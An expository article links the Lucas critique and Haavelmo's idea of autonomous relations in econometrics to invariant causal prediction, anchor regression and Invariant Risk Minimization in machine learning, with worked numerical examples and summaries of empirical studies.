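# Structural parameters in economics and invariant causal mechanisms in machine learning

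## Structural parameters and autonomous relations in economics

A structural parameter, also called a deep parameter, is a quantity in an economic model that keeps its value when policy changes. Economists usually look for such quantities in preferences and technology, such as how willing workers are to shift hours from one year to the next or how much output a machine yields. A reduced-form relation is a fitted statistical relation that mixes structural parameters with the policy in force when the data were collected. It can look identical to a structural relation on a chart, but it changes when a government or central bank changes policy, which is also when policymakers most want a forecast.

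Machine learning has a related problem, in that a program that predicts well on data from one hospital may fail on data from another. Researchers have therefore searched for relations that stay fixed when the data source changes. Some trace this search to economists of the 1930s and 1940s, who called such relations autonomous. The best-known statement of the problem in economics came later, from Robert Lucas in 1976.

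### The Lucas critique

By the early 1970s economists were using large econometric models, systems of equations fitted to past national data, to advise on policy. Many of the models implied a lasting trade-off, in which a country that accepted more inflation would get less unemployment. Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), wrote the economy of such models as

y(t+1) = F(y(t), x(t), θ, ε(t)).

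Here y(t) is the state of the economy; x(t) is the set of outside forces acting on it, including policy; ε(t) is a random shock; and θ is the set of parameters that economists estimate from past data. An economist compares two policies by evaluating F on a future path of x for each. The comparison is valid only if θ stays the same when the behavior of x changes.

Lucas saw no reason why θ should stay fixed when policy changes. F and θ summarize the decisions of households and firms, which depend partly on what people expect x to do. Suppose policy follows a rule x(t) = G(y(t), λ, η(t)), with parameters λ and a disturbance η(t). When people learn of a new λ, they revise their forecasts and then their decisions, which changes the estimates of θ, so θ is a function of λ.

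A stripped-down version of Lucas's own model of the Phillips curve, the observed relation between inflation and output or employment, puts numbers on the failure. Let y be output in percent above its normal level and π inflation in percent. Producers raise output only when inflation outruns what they expected:

y = 0.5(π − expected π).

The central bank holds inflation at λ percent on average, with random misses, and everybody knows λ. While λ is 2, an economist who plots output y against inflation π finds the line y = −1 + 0.5π, which may fit well for decades. The bank then asks what would happen if inflation averaged 6. The line predicts −1 + 0.5 × 6 = 2, or output permanently 2 percent above normal. But people would now expect inflation of 6, so the true relation would become y = −3 + 0.5π, and output would average 0, its normal level. The structural slope of 0.5 stays the same, but the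 intercept is −0.5λ, which nobody could have seen while λ was constant.

The errors can be large. For a tax credit on investment, Lucas compared the usual method, which treats any credit as permanent, with a credit that firms know to be temporary and therefore hurry to use. When the credit stays off for five years on average and then on for one, its effect on investment was about 4.5 times as large as the usual method implied. A good forecasting record was not a defence of the usual method, because forecasters of the time routinely adjusted their intercepts after a run of errors in one direction. These adjustments keep next quarter's forecast close but do not help predict the effects of a new policy. Lucas proposed estimating the function θ(λ) itself, which he thought feasible for policies that take the form of announced and understood rules, and hopeless for improvised ones.

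Even the slope of 0.5 stays fixed only if policy changes average inflation without changing its volatility. In Lucas's fuller model, each producer sees only the price in its own market and has to guess whether a rise is local, which would justify extra output, or part of a general rise in prices. The slope is β·τ²/(σ² + τ²), where β measures how readily producers shift output over time, τ² is the variance of local prices around the general level, and σ² is the variance of the general level around what people expected. With β = 1 and equal variances, the slope is 0.5. If the central bank lets prices become erratic and σ² triples, producers learn to respond less to a rise in their own price, and the slope falls to 0.25.

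### Autonomy before Lucas

Lucas wrote that the founders of econometrics had anticipated most of his criticism. In 1938 the Norwegian economist Ragnar Frisch wrote a memorandum, *Autonomy of Economic Relations*, for a conference on the business-cycle models that Jan Tinbergen had built for the League of Nations. Trygve Haavelmo (1944) took the term "autonomy" from Frisch in *The Probability Approach in Econometrics* and illustrated it with an example that economists still use. A driver who records a car's throttle pressure and top speed on a flat, dry road will find a very accurate relation between them. The relation is good enough for driving at a chosen speed on that road, but it explains nothing about the engine, and any change in a working part can break it. Haavelmo said that such a relation has little autonomy because it depends on a great many other relations all holding. The laws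 of friction and thermodynamics are highly autonomous because each describes one part of the mechanism whatever happens in the others.

He also defined autonomy in terms of the class of all structures that might describe the economy in any conceivable situation. The larger the share of these structures in which a relation holds, the more autonomous the relation is. An equation derived by combining several others holds only where all of them hold, so it can never be more autonomous than any of them and is usually less so.

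One of Haavelmo's examples closely resembles Lucas's. In a simple economy, prices rise when banks lend more than savers deposit, and banks lend more when their interest rate is low. Suppose that for some years the banks start raising the rate whenever lending exceeds deposits. Records from those years will show prices and interest rates rising together. A higher rate lowers prices in this economy, but someone reading the records might conclude that it raises them. The pattern exists only because of the banks' habit, so it is useless for judging a different interest policy. Haavelmo added that no formal method can distinguish an equation that is useful for this purpose from one that isn't, since the two may have the same algebraic form. Distinguishing them requires knowledge of how the economy works.

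In Haavelmo's scheme, a policy change replaces one equation while the others continue to hold. Lucas added that the others may not hold. Christopher Sims restates this critique in *Structural VAR's* (2002), writing that the parameters of monetary policy enter many equations through people's expectations, so an economist who replaces only the policy equation will get the wrong answer.

Leonid Hurwicz had already defined the term in a 1962 article, calling a model structural if it lets its user predict the effects of known types of intervention. A relation is therefore structural only with respect to a stated class of changes. The slope of 0.5, for example, is structural for changes in average inflation but not for changes in volatility. Sims complains that usage has since drifted, and that economists now apply the word to any model whose parameters have a behavioural interpretation, including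 some with no policy equation and no evident intervention whose effects they could predict.

Policy invariance is easy to confuse with three other properties.

Constancy over time is different from invariance to policy changes. The line y = −1 + 0.5π stays constant as long as the central bank keeps λ at 2, but this is no evidence that the line would still hold if the bank changed λ. Conversely, a production function may shift every year with technology and still not respond to policy.

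Causation is another. Pressing the throttle does make the car go faster, yet the measured relation fails on a hill.

The last question is whether data can reveal the parameter. James Heckman (2010) argues in *Building Bridges Between Structural and Program Evaluation Approaches to Evaluating Policy* that defining a causal effect and identifying it from data are separate tasks. In the worked example, while λ is 2, the theory that y = 0.5(π − λ) and the theory that output obeys y = −1 + 0.5π fit every observation equally well. More data from the same years cannot distinguish the two theories, so doing so requires either economic theory or data from a period with a different λ.

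### The same ideas as causal models

Computer scientists and statisticians now usually express all this with structural causal models, sets of equations that each give one variable as a function of its direct causes and some noise. Each equation is a mechanism. An intervention is a change to one or more mechanisms from outside the system. An environment is a setting that produces data with its own distribution, such as a hospital, a country, an experimental condition, or a monetary regime.

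The worked example has three mechanisms. Inflation equals λ plus noise, expected inflation equals λ, and output equals half the difference between them, optionally plus noise. Moving λ from 2 to 6 is an intervention that changes the first two mechanisms but not the third. The years before and after the change are two environments. The relation of output to inflation and expected inflation together is invariant across these environments, but the relation of output to inflation alone is not. In these terms, the economist's mistake was to leave out a direct cause, expected inflation. This account assumes that one mechanism can change while the others stay the same, and machine-learning researchers have built that assumption into what they call the independent causal mechanisms principle.

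In a discussion printed in *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, Haavelmo pointed out that the link between an old economic regime and a new one may be a parameter, and need not be the expected value of y for a given x. In the example, expected output at 4 percent inflation drops from 1 to −1 when λ changes, but the parameter of 0.5 stays the same. A method that looks only for stable predictions would miss this parameter.

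Some economists have criticized the translation. In *Causality and Econometrics*, Heckman and Pinto (2023) compare the causal model of Frisch and Haavelmo with the do-calculus, the rules Judea Pearl and colleagues developed for reasoning about interventions on a causal graph. Heckman and Pinto object to economists adopting the newer framework uncritically.

### Are deep parameters stable?

After 1976, many macroeconomists rebuilt their models on preferences, technology and explicit expectations, hoping that the parameters would be stable. Whether they are is an empirical question, and the record is poor. In *Causal Parameters and Policy Analysis in Economics*, Heckman (1999) judged that economic data "have not yielded many stable structural parameters".

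Arturo Estrella and Jeffrey Fuhrer (1999), in *Are "Deep" Parameters Stable?*, tested parameter stability directly by comparing small models on quarterly US data from 1966 to 1997. Each model has an equation for inflation, an equation for demand and a rule for the Federal Reserve's interest rate. In the backward-looking model, inflation and output depend on their own past values, the kind of specification Lucas had criticized. In the forward-looking models, the inflation and demand equations follow from optimizing behaviour, and people have rational expectations. One version has purely random errors, and the other allows errors that persist from quarter to quarter.

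The natural experiment was the Federal Reserve's change of operating procedures in October 1979, under its new chairman, Paul Volcker. Estrella and Fuhrer also allowed for breaks in 1982, when the procedures largely reverted, and in 1987, when Alan Greenspan took over. They fitted each model twice, first letting the inflation and demand parameters differ between periods and then forcing them to be equal, and measured how much worse the second version fit. A small p-value is evidence that the parameters were not stable.

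| Model | Break in 1979 | Breaks in 1979, 1982 and 1987 | Break date unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backward-looking | 0.35 | 0.19 | 0.019 |
| Forward-looking, random errors | 9 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 5 × 10⁻²³ | below 0.001 |
| Forward-looking, persistent errors | 0.0015 | 0.013 | below 0.001 |

The models with deep parameters broke and the backward-looking one held at the known dates, which is roughly the reverse of what the critique implies. But this result is somewhat weaker than it first appears. The simple forward-looking model failed only through its intercepts, which reflected a shift in average inflation and output. Its remaining parameters passed, but the model fitted so badly that almost anything would have passed. The backward-looking model also failed once the test searched for the break date instead of assuming it. Estrella and Fuhrer add that passing such a test shows stability only across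 the policy shifts that actually occurred. Their results still show that optimizing foundations do not guarantee a stable model.

In *How Structural Are Structural Parameters?*, Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Juan Rubio-Ramírez (2007) estimated a modern model of the US economy in which some parameters drift over time and people in the model know that they drift. Such models commonly assume that each firm has a fixed chance of being able to change its price each quarter, and economists treat that chance as structural. In the estimates, the chance was higher when inflation was high, as one would expect if firms face a cost of changing prices and decide when to pay it. That cost may be a deep parameter, but the chance of a price change looks like a reduced-form summary of how firms respond to policy, so Lucas's argument applies to it as well.

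Defenders of the structural programme reply that a forward-looking model can fail because it describes people's aims or expectations wrongly, in which case the test rejects that model but not Lucas's reasoning. Estrella and Fuhrer themselves do not consider the attempt to build such models misguided. The tests may also be weak. Jesper Lindé (2001), in *Testing for the Lucas Critique*, simulated an economy in which the critique held by construction and found that a standard test often failed to detect this in samples as short as the ones economists have. Some failures also came from models that nobody had checked first. Heckman recalls a 1986 paper by Robert LaLonde, which many economists read as proof that structural methods could not reproduce the results of a job-training experiment. When Heckman and Joseph Hotz discarded the models that did not fit the data from before the training, the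 remaining models came close to the experimental result.

These replies support the argument more than the claim that any particular parameter is deep. A model builder who calls a parameter deep is conjecturing which changes will leave it unaltered, and that conjecture needs to be tested against changes of that kind.

### Predicting policy effects without the full model

Jacob Marschak pointed out in 1953 that many policy questions can be answered without knowing every deep parameter. It is often enough to know some combination of parameters that does not vary under the policies in question, and the combination may be much easier to estimate than its parts. Heckman calls this Marschak's Maxim.

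Alisdair McKay and Christian Wolf (2023), in *What Can Time-Series Evidence Tell Us About Policy Counterfactuals?*, worked out a version for macroeconomics. They assume that the economy is approximately linear and that households and firms respond to the path they expect policy to take, regardless of the rule that generates it. Then an economist can imitate a new rule with a suitable combination of surprises about today's policy and about policy in later quarters. If the economist can estimate the effects of each kind of surprise from past data, they can also work out the effects of the new rule without estimating preferences or technology.

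In the worked example, an analyst would need to know that an unexpected point of inflation raises output by 0.5 and that a point the bank announces beforehand has no effect on output. Together, these imply that a well-understood move to 6 percent leaves average output at 0. In practice, suitable surprises are hard to find. The method requires news about policy at every horizon, but the historical record contains only a few usable kinds, so economists have to approximate. The second assumption can also fail, as it does in Lucas's fuller model, where a more erratic policy changes how producers interpret their own prices and therefore changes the 0.5.

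## Independent causal mechanisms and invariant causal prediction

Lucas and his successors relied on economic theory to decide which parameters would stay the same when policy changed. Statisticians and machine-learning researchers have tried to rely more on data. They assume that a change in the world usually alters a few mechanisms and leaves the rest unchanged, and they look for relations that held in every environment they have data from. The task is easiest when researchers have already measured the candidate causes and only need to find out which of them affect the target.

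### Mechanisms that change separately

*Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues, 2021) calls the assumption the independent causal mechanisms principle. The principle is that the process that generates a system's variables consists of "autonomous modules that do not inform or influence each other". Under this principle, changing one mechanism does not change the others, and knowing one gives no information about the others.

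Their example is the altitude A and average temperature T of weather stations in Austria and Switzerland. Altitude affects temperature, so the causal way to split the joint distribution is

P(A, T) = P(A) · P(T | A).

The two countries have stations at different altitudes, so P(A) differs. But air cools with height in much the same way in both, so P(T | A) should be nearly the same, and a forecaster who learned it in Austria can use it in Switzerland. The factorization P(T) · P(A | T) is equally valid mathematically, but neither factor can be transferred from one country to the other. For example, a station with a mean temperature of 5 degrees is likely to be at a lower altitude in a country where most stations are in valleys than in one where many are on peaks.

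The independence is between mechanisms, so the variables themselves can be strongly correlated, as altitude and temperature are. For example, a list of Austrian station heights gives no information about how fast air cools with altitude. Schölkopf and colleagues formalize this idea using data compression. Two mechanisms, written as strings of bits, are independent when compressing them together saves no space over compressing them separately.

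The sparse mechanism shift hypothesis, derived from the principle of independent causal mechanisms, is that small changes in a distribution tend to affect only a few factors of the causal factorization. In a non-causal factorization, a change to one physical mechanism may alter most of the factors at once. The hypothesis is a conjecture about typical changes, and it does not specify how small a change must be or how often the pattern must hold.

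Schölkopf and colleagues credit the economist Haavelmo with an early statement of the principle's first claim. They also cite John Aldrich's history of autonomy in economics and, with it, a question from a preface by Frisch as the most basic one to ask about any relation: "How autonomous is it?"

### Decision rules and the policy rule

The principle is hard to apply to an economy. In the inflation example, people's forecasts change whenever the central bank changes λ, its average inflation rate, so changing one mechanism changes another. Anyone who knows the bank's rule can also work out what well-informed people will expect, so knowing one mechanism reveals the other. At best, independence can hold for the preferences and technology behind people's decisions, such as the 0.5 by which producers respond to surprise inflation, though even that number changed when policy became more erratic.

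A modeller can partly fix this by treating λ as a variable that causes both inflation and expectations. The equation "expected inflation equals λ" then still holds after the bank's move. Like Lucas's proposal, this fix works only for rules that people understand.

Weichwald and Peters (2020), in *Causality in cognitive neuroscience*, discuss the Lucas critique in asking whether brain researchers can rely on invariance. They think invariance is more plausible in the brain than in the economy, whose many players can adapt their behaviour to a new policy. Cognitive mechanisms also adapt, but perhaps not within a day, so some of them plausibly stay the same while an experimenter changes what a person sees. On this view, invariance is safest to assume where the parts of a system respond to one another slowly or not at all.

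### Invariant causal prediction

Haavelmo reasoned from causes to invariance. If a model contains the direct causes of a variable, its prediction of that variable still holds after interventions on other variables. Bühlmann (2018), in *Invariance, Causality and Robustness*, writes that the reverse inference, from invariance to causes, had received no attention until recently. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned this reverse inference into a statistical method, usually called invariant causal prediction.

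The method takes a target Y, a list of candidate predictors, and data from at least two environments. It assumes that some set S* of the predictors satisfies, in every environment,

Y = μ + γ · X(S*) + ε,

where X(S*) stands for the predictors in S*. The intercept μ and the coefficients γ are the same everywhere. So is the distribution of the noise ε, which is also independent of the predictors in S*. The predictors themselves may behave differently in each environment. In a linear structural causal model the direct causes of Y form such a set, provided that the environments differ only through interventions on variables other than Y and that no hidden variable affects both Y and its causes. Nobody needs to know which variables the interventions hit.

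The procedure has three steps.

1. For every subset of the predictors, including the empty one, test whether the relation of Y to that subset is the same in all environments. A quick version fits one regression to the pooled data and checks whether its errors have the same mean and variance in each environment.
2. Keep every subset that the test does not reject at a chosen level α, such as 5 percent.
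3. Return the predictors that belong to all the subsets kept.

With probability at least 1 − α, every variable returned belongs to S*. The test wrongly rejects S* with probability at most α, and if it keeps S*, the variables common to all the kept subsets must lie inside S*. The number of subsets tested does not affect this guarantee, because the procedure can return a false cause only if the test rejects S*.

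The drawback of this protection is that the method often returns few causes or none. With a single environment, every relation is trivially invariant, so the empty set of predictors passes the test and the method returns no causes. Adding environments can only enlarge the set of causes that the method could find with unlimited data. Peters and colleagues prove that, in a linear model with normally distributed noise, this set includes every cause if, for example, each predictor has an environment in which a suitable intervention changes that predictor alone.

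Many violations of the assumptions also lead the method to return no causes. Bühlmann notes that this happens when the environment acts on Y directly. Under a standard technical condition, no subset is then invariant, so with enough data the test rejects them all. Hidden common causes are a little worse, since the output may then include indirect causes of Y.

Peters and colleagues supported this with simulations, generating 1,000 data sets from each of 100 random linear models and setting α at 5 percent. For each model, invariant causal prediction returned a false cause in at most about 5 percent of data sets, while every competing method had error rates of 40 percent or more in some models. But it was the best method for recovering the exact set of causes in only 23 of the 100 models. LiNGAM, another method, was best in 54, though it does not guarantee a limit on the error rate.

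The test in the first step is a weak point when the relation may not be linear. *Model-based causal feature selection for general response types* (Kook, Saengkyongam and colleagues, 2023) extends the method to targets such as yes-or-no outcomes, counts and survival times. It assumes a particular family of regression models because, with continuous predictors, no test can both control its error rate and detect violations without some restriction on the possible relations.

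### A worked example

Let X1 have variance v, let Y = X1 + noise, and let X2 = Y + noise, where the two noise terms are independent and have variance 1. X1 causes Y, and Y causes X2. In the first environment v is 1, and in the second it is 9. In the third, v is 1 again, but the noise in X2 has variance 4 instead of 1. The table gives the best linear prediction of Y from each subset of the predictors X1 and X2.

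| Predictors | v = 1 | v = 9 | v = 1, noisier X2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | variance of Y is 2 | variance of Y is 10 | variance of Y is 2 |
| X1 | slope 1 | slope 1 | slope 1 |
| X2 | slope 2/3 | slope 10/11 | slope 1/3 |
| X1 and X2 | weights 1/2 and 1/2 | weights 1/2 and 1/2 | weights 0.8 and 0.2 |

An analyst with plenty of data from the first two environments would reject the empty subset and {X2}, and accept {X1} and {X1, X2}. The subset {X1, X2} passes because, once X1 is known, its variance doesn't affect how the two variables should be combined to predict the target. The intersection of the accepted subsets is {X1}, the right answer.

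{X1, X2} is thus invariant even though X2 does not cause Y, but only as long as no one intervenes on X2. Adding the third environment breaks this invariance and leaves {X1} as the only subset that passes. If the analyst has only the first and third environments, the empty subset passes too, since Y has variance 2 in both. The method then returns the empty set, because an intervention on an effect can rule out that effect without identifying the causes.

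Invariance is therefore always relative to the interventions that produced the data, as Weichwald and Peters stress with a similar example. Hurwicz had made much the same point about the word "structural". In the inflation example, λ is 2 in the first period and 6 in the second, but output fluctuates around its normal level in the same way in both. The empty subset passes the invariance test, so the method identifies no cause of output, even if the data include people's expectations.

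### Deleting genes in yeast

The best-known test of the method used data on the activity of 6,170 yeast genes, with 160 samples of ordinary yeast and 1,479 samples from strains that each lack one gene. Peters and colleagues took each gene in turn as the target and looked for other genes that affect its activity. They treated ordinary yeast as one environment and pooled two-thirds of the deletion strains as the other. They held back the remaining third to check the results, and left out any strain that lacked the target gene. To keep the search manageable, they first used a standard prediction method to pick ten candidate causes for each target, then tested subsets of at most three.

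A claimed cause counted as correct if deleting that gene pushed the target gene's activity into the top or bottom 1 percent of its range in ordinary yeast. Six of the method's eight testable gene pairs were correct, whereas random guessing would be right 9.2 percent of the time. Each competing method got only one or two of its eight strongest pairs right, which random guessing could also produce.

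The result of six correct pairs out of eight comes from a small sample and depends somewhat on the settings. With a different method of picking candidates, five of eight were correct. Also accepting models that fitted the data less well produced 21 pairs, of which nine were correct. Every variant still beat guessing by a wide margin. The experiment shows more clearly that the method finds very few of the causes. If 9.2 percent of pairs are real effects by the same criterion, the roughly nine million pairs included about 800,000 real effects.

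Social scientists usually have to rely on environments that nobody designed, since they cannot intervene on one variable at a time as a laboratory does when it deletes single genes. In the same paper, Peters and colleagues asked what leads American pupils to complete a college degree. They split 4,739 pupils by whether they lived more than 10 miles from a four-year college, assuming that distance affects graduation, if at all, only through other measured variables. The test accepted 1,565 of the 8,192 possible subsets of predictors. Across all the accepted subsets, only the pupil's test score and having a father without a degree had effects clearly different from zero. The finding is plausible, but no experiment exists to check it, and invariance was tested only between pupils living nearer to and farther from a college.

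### Why causes give the smallest worst-case error

People who only want good predictions may not care which variables are causes. For them the case for invariance rests on a theorem about worst cases, which Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, state for linear models. Choose coefficients b to solve

min over b of max over F of E_F[(Y − b · X)²],

where F ranges over all the distributions that interventions on the predictors can produce, however strong, with no intervention on Y. The solution is the vector of causal coefficients.

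Bing, Wahl and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance & Causal Representation Learning*, give a short proof that also covers nonlinear relations. Suppose Y = f(X) + noise, and an intervention fixes all the predictors at some value a. A prediction function g then has expected squared error (f(a) − g(a))² plus the variance of the noise. For g = f, the first term is zero for every a. Any other g differs from f at some point, and an intervention that fixes the predictors there makes its error larger than the noise variance. So f alone has the smallest worst-case error.

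The worked example shows which premise does the work. If the noise in X2 has variance s, then the predictor aX1 + bX2 has mean squared error

(1 − a − b)²v + (1 − b)² + b²s.

When both v and s can grow without limit, the error stays bounded only if a = 1 and b = 0. This is the causal predictor, and its error is always 1. When only v can change, the best choice is a = b = 1/2, which uses the effect X2 and halves the error to 0.5. But if someone later disturbs X2 and raises s above 3, this predictor has a larger error than the causal one.

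The assumption that no intervention acts on the target matters just as much. If an intervention adds t to Y, the causal predictor's error rises to 1 + t², but predicting that Y equals X2 still gives an error of 1 because X2 moves with Y. Rothenhäusler and colleagues give a similar example in which the predictor and target share a hidden cause. When the hidden cause shifts, the causal coefficient predicts worse than ordinary regression at every size of shift.

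*Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning* (Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2018) proves a version of the theorem that does not mention causes. It assumes there is a set of predictors whose relation to Y was the same in all the training environments and will be the same in the new one. Researchers can test the first condition on their data but not the second, and Rojas-Carulla and colleagues believe that nothing useful can be proved about an unseen environment without some such assumption.

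They also point out that the intersection step, which protects against false causes, leads to poor predictions. When all environments are alike, invariant causal prediction returns no predictors, although using every predictor would be best. Their own method chooses the subset that predicts best among those that pass the test. In the example where only v changes, it would choose {X1, X2}.

The worst case may never occur, so the average error matters too. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues analyze a case where one predictor is an effect of Y and the strength of that effect varies randomly between environments. If the strength averages zero, leaving that predictor out gives an average error no higher than pooling all the data and using every predictor. If the average is not zero, leaving it out is guaranteed to help only when the strength varies enough between environments.

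### Anchor regression

When shifts are mild, the causal predictor gives up accuracy for protection that nobody needs. Rothenhäusler and colleagues designed anchor regression as a compromise. It uses an "anchor" A, a variable that nothing else in the system affects, such as a label for the environment. The method splits each prediction error into the part that a linear function of A can predict and the part that it cannot, and minimizes

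E[(unpredictable part)²] + γ · E[(predictable part)²].

With γ = 1, the method is ordinary least squares. As γ grows, it puts a heavier penalty on errors that vary with the environment. In the limit it becomes instrumental variables, the economists' method of estimating an effect using only the variation in the predictors that comes from an outside source. Econometricians had used estimators of the same algebraic form since the 1950s to estimate structural parameters.

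In a linear model, anchor regression minimizes the worst-case error over shifts that are in the same directions as those the anchor caused in training and up to √γ times as large. An analyst who expects a future shift about twice as large as those in the training data would therefore set γ near 4.

Their main example has a hidden cause H of both variables, with X = A + H + noise and Y = X + 2H + noise, where A is +1 or −1 and everything else has variance 1. The causal coefficient of X is 1, while least squares gives about 1.67 because it picks up the influence of H. Anchor regression with γ = 5 gives about 1.29. Replacing A by a fixed shift in X produces these mean squared errors:

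| Shift in X | Least squares | Anchor regression, γ = 5 | Causal coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 5.0 | 4.3 | 5.0 |
| 4 | 10.3 | 5.3 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 47.7 | 12.2 | 5.0 |

Ordinary regression outperforms the causal coefficient until the shift is twice as large as any in the training data, and anchor regression does so until the shift reaches about 3.5.

Unlike instrumental variables, anchor regression allows the anchor to act directly on Y or on hidden causes. The analyst can then no longer recover the causal coefficients, but the bound on worst-case error still holds for shifts of the kind already seen, though not for shifts in a new direction. Bühlmann reports that anchor regression performs slightly worse than least squares when no new shift occurs.

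The choice of model can matter more than the choice of γ. Bühlmann combined the anchor penalty with random forests, which average many decision trees and extrapolate badly beyond their training data. In one simulation with strong shifts and a partly linear relation, adding the penalty to a random forest doubled its median error. When he added a linear component to the model, the same penalty cut the median error by 83 percent.

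## Learning invariant features from raw data

The methods described so far start from a list of measured variables that might be causes. A photograph instead provides many thousands of pixel values. None of these values makes the animal in the picture a cow, and there are far too many subsets of pixels to test one by one. A program that relies on causes must therefore first construct the relevant variables from the pixels.

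### Cows, camels and Invariant Risk Minimization

In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky et al. (2019) imagine a neural network trained to distinguish cows from camels, using photographs in which most cows stand in green pastures and most camels in deserts. The network learns to classify green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels, so it misclassifies a cow on a sandy beach. The background is a spurious feature, an input whose correlation with the target changes from one environment to another.

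Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimization (ERM), minimizes the average error on the pooled data, so it uses any correlation that lowers that error. Suppose the photographs come from two countries, and cows stand on grass in 80 percent of the pictures from one and 90 percent of those from the other. The difference between countries suggests that the background is unreliable, but pooling the pictures hides this difference.

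Invariant Risk Minimization (IRM) keeps the environments separate. It splits the predictor into a representation Φ, which turns a picture into features, and a classifier w, which turns the features into a prediction. The objective is to

minimize Σₑ Rₑ(w∘Φ) over Φ and w,

subject to w being the best possible classifier on top of Φ in every training environment e.

Here Rₑ is the average error in environment e, and w∘Φ means applying Φ and then w. The constraint rules out background features, because the best classifiers for the two countries would weight them differently. With the usual measures of error, the constraint amounts to requiring pictures with the same features to have the same average label in every environment. Invariant causal prediction requires the whole distribution of errors to match, so IRM is more tolerant of a target that is noisier in some environments than in others.

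This problem is hard to solve directly, since checking the constraint means training a new classifier in every environment for each candidate Φ. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore proposed a practical version, IRMv1:

minimize Σₑ [ Rₑ(Φ) + λ · (dRₑ(w·Φ)/dw at w = 1)² ] over Φ.

Now Φ produces the prediction itself, and w is a single number, fixed at 1, that multiplies it. The derivative measures how quickly the error in environment e would change if w increased slightly, scaling up all the predictions. It is zero when no small rescaling would reduce the error. The number λ sets the weight of this penalty, and λ = 0 gives ERM.

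In the earlier worked example, X1 causes Y and Y causes X2. When X2 alone is used to predict Y, its best weight is 2/3 in the first environment, where X1 has variance 1, and 10/11 in the second, where X1 has variance 9. If Φ = (2/3)·X2, the penalty is zero in the first environment but positive in the second, because the error there falls as w rises from 1 to about 1.36. If Φ = X1, the penalty is zero in both environments.

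### The Colored MNIST experiment

Arjovsky and colleagues tested the method on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, which they altered in three steps.

1. They gave digits 0 to 4 the label 0 and digits 5 to 9 the label 1.
2. They flipped 25 percent of the labels at random, so that the shape of the digit predicts the label at most 75 percent of the time.
3. They coloured each image red or green to match its final label, but made the colour disagree with the label 20 percent of the time in one training environment, 10 percent in the other and 90 percent in the test environment.

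Colour therefore predicts the label better than shape does in the training data, but very poorly in the test data. The table gives the percentage of images that each model classified correctly.

| Model | Training environments | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4 | 17.1 |
| IRM | 70.8 | 66.9 |
| ERM on images without colour | 73.5 | 73.0 |
| Best possible invariant model | 75 | 75 |

IRM learned to rely mostly on shape, although nobody had specified which feature to ignore. But Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) point out in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that the comparison favoured IRM, because Arjovsky and colleagues had tried many random settings for it and kept the one that did best when the test environment was included. Kamath and colleagues reran the experiment with a squared-error loss and looked at the whole range of random settings. IRM still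 had a much lower test error than ERM. However, choosing the settings using only the training environments would have produced a model that did worse on the test than one that always predicts the midpoint between the two labels.

### Too few environments

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) analyzes when minimizing the IRM objective yields the right features. In its model, each picture is a function of invariant features, whose relation to the label never changes, and d spurious features, whose average for each label differs between environments. If the function is linear, IRM finds the best invariant predictor when there are more than d training environments. With d or fewer environments, the solution uses spurious features and has a lower training error than the best invariant predictor.

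For example, suppose there are two spurious features with equal noise. For cows they average 2 and 1 in the first environment, and 1 and 2 in the second. For camels the signs are reversed. Neither feature is invariant, but their sum averages 3 for cows in both environments, so the best classifier based on the sum is the same in both. If the averages for cows become −2 and −1 in a new environment, that classifier gets most animals wrong. If a third training environment had averages of 3 and 1 for cows, the sum would have varied across the training environments. But photographs may have many spurious features, and most data sets come from only a few environments.

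When the function is nonlinear, adding environments may not help. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that uses only invariant features on inputs close to the training data and switches to the ERM solution everywhere else. Almost all the training data fall in the first region, so the IRM penalty is close to zero. In a sufficiently different environment, almost all the data fall in the second region, and if the spurious correlations are reversed there, the predictor is nearly always wrong. Similar results hold for several successors to IRM. The construction proves that the objective permits such a predictor but does not show that training would find it. Kamath and colleagues add that the construction depends on environments that barely overlap, which lets a model in effect memorize where each one lies.

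### The gap between the objective and IRMv1

Kamath and colleagues found a different failure that occurs even with unlimited data and many environments. They reduced Colored MNIST to two bits, one for shape and one for colour, and set the label to +1 or −1. Shape differs from the label 10 percent of the time in every environment. Colour differs from it 20 percent of the time in one training environment, 25 percent in the other, and 90 percent in the test environment. The table gives half the mean squared error, with the IRMv1 penalty enforced strictly.

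| Predictor | First training environment | Second training environment | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| IRM, original objective | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1, strict penalty | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Always 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The original objective works as intended, but the practical version, IRMv1, does worse than ERM in the test, and raising λ makes it rely more on colour. This happens because the penalty checks only whether multiplying all the predictions by one number would reduce the error. When the shape suggests +1 and the colour −1, IRMv1 predicts 0.29. The average label in such cases is about 0.38 in the first environment and 0.50 in the second, so the prediction is not invariant, but errors in other cases offset this one, and no common rescaling reduces the total error. Adding any number of training environments in which colour disagrees less than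 28 percent of the time leaves the result unchanged.

When Kamath and colleagues trained neural networks on coloured digits with these percentages, IRMv1 lost its advantage over ERM, and the two had about the same test error. The calculation predicts that a perfectly trained IRMv1 model would do worse than ERM, but this did not happen. Strict enforcement is also fragile. In a related example with three environments, changing the percentages by half a point or less, as sampling error might, left "always 0" as the solution.

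### Comparisons with ordinary training

By 2020 researchers had published dozens of methods for generalizing to new domains (the field's usual term for environments), but had tested them with different networks and different ways of choosing settings. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2021) compared fourteen of these methods, including ERM and IRM, on seven image datasets. Its testbed, DomainBed, holds out one domain at a time and gives every method the same network and the same number of attempts at finding good settings. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained 58,000 models and found that no method beat ERM by more than one percentage point on average. Choosing ERM's settings with some data from the test domain raised its score by 2.3 points, a larger gain than any specialized method achieved over ERM.

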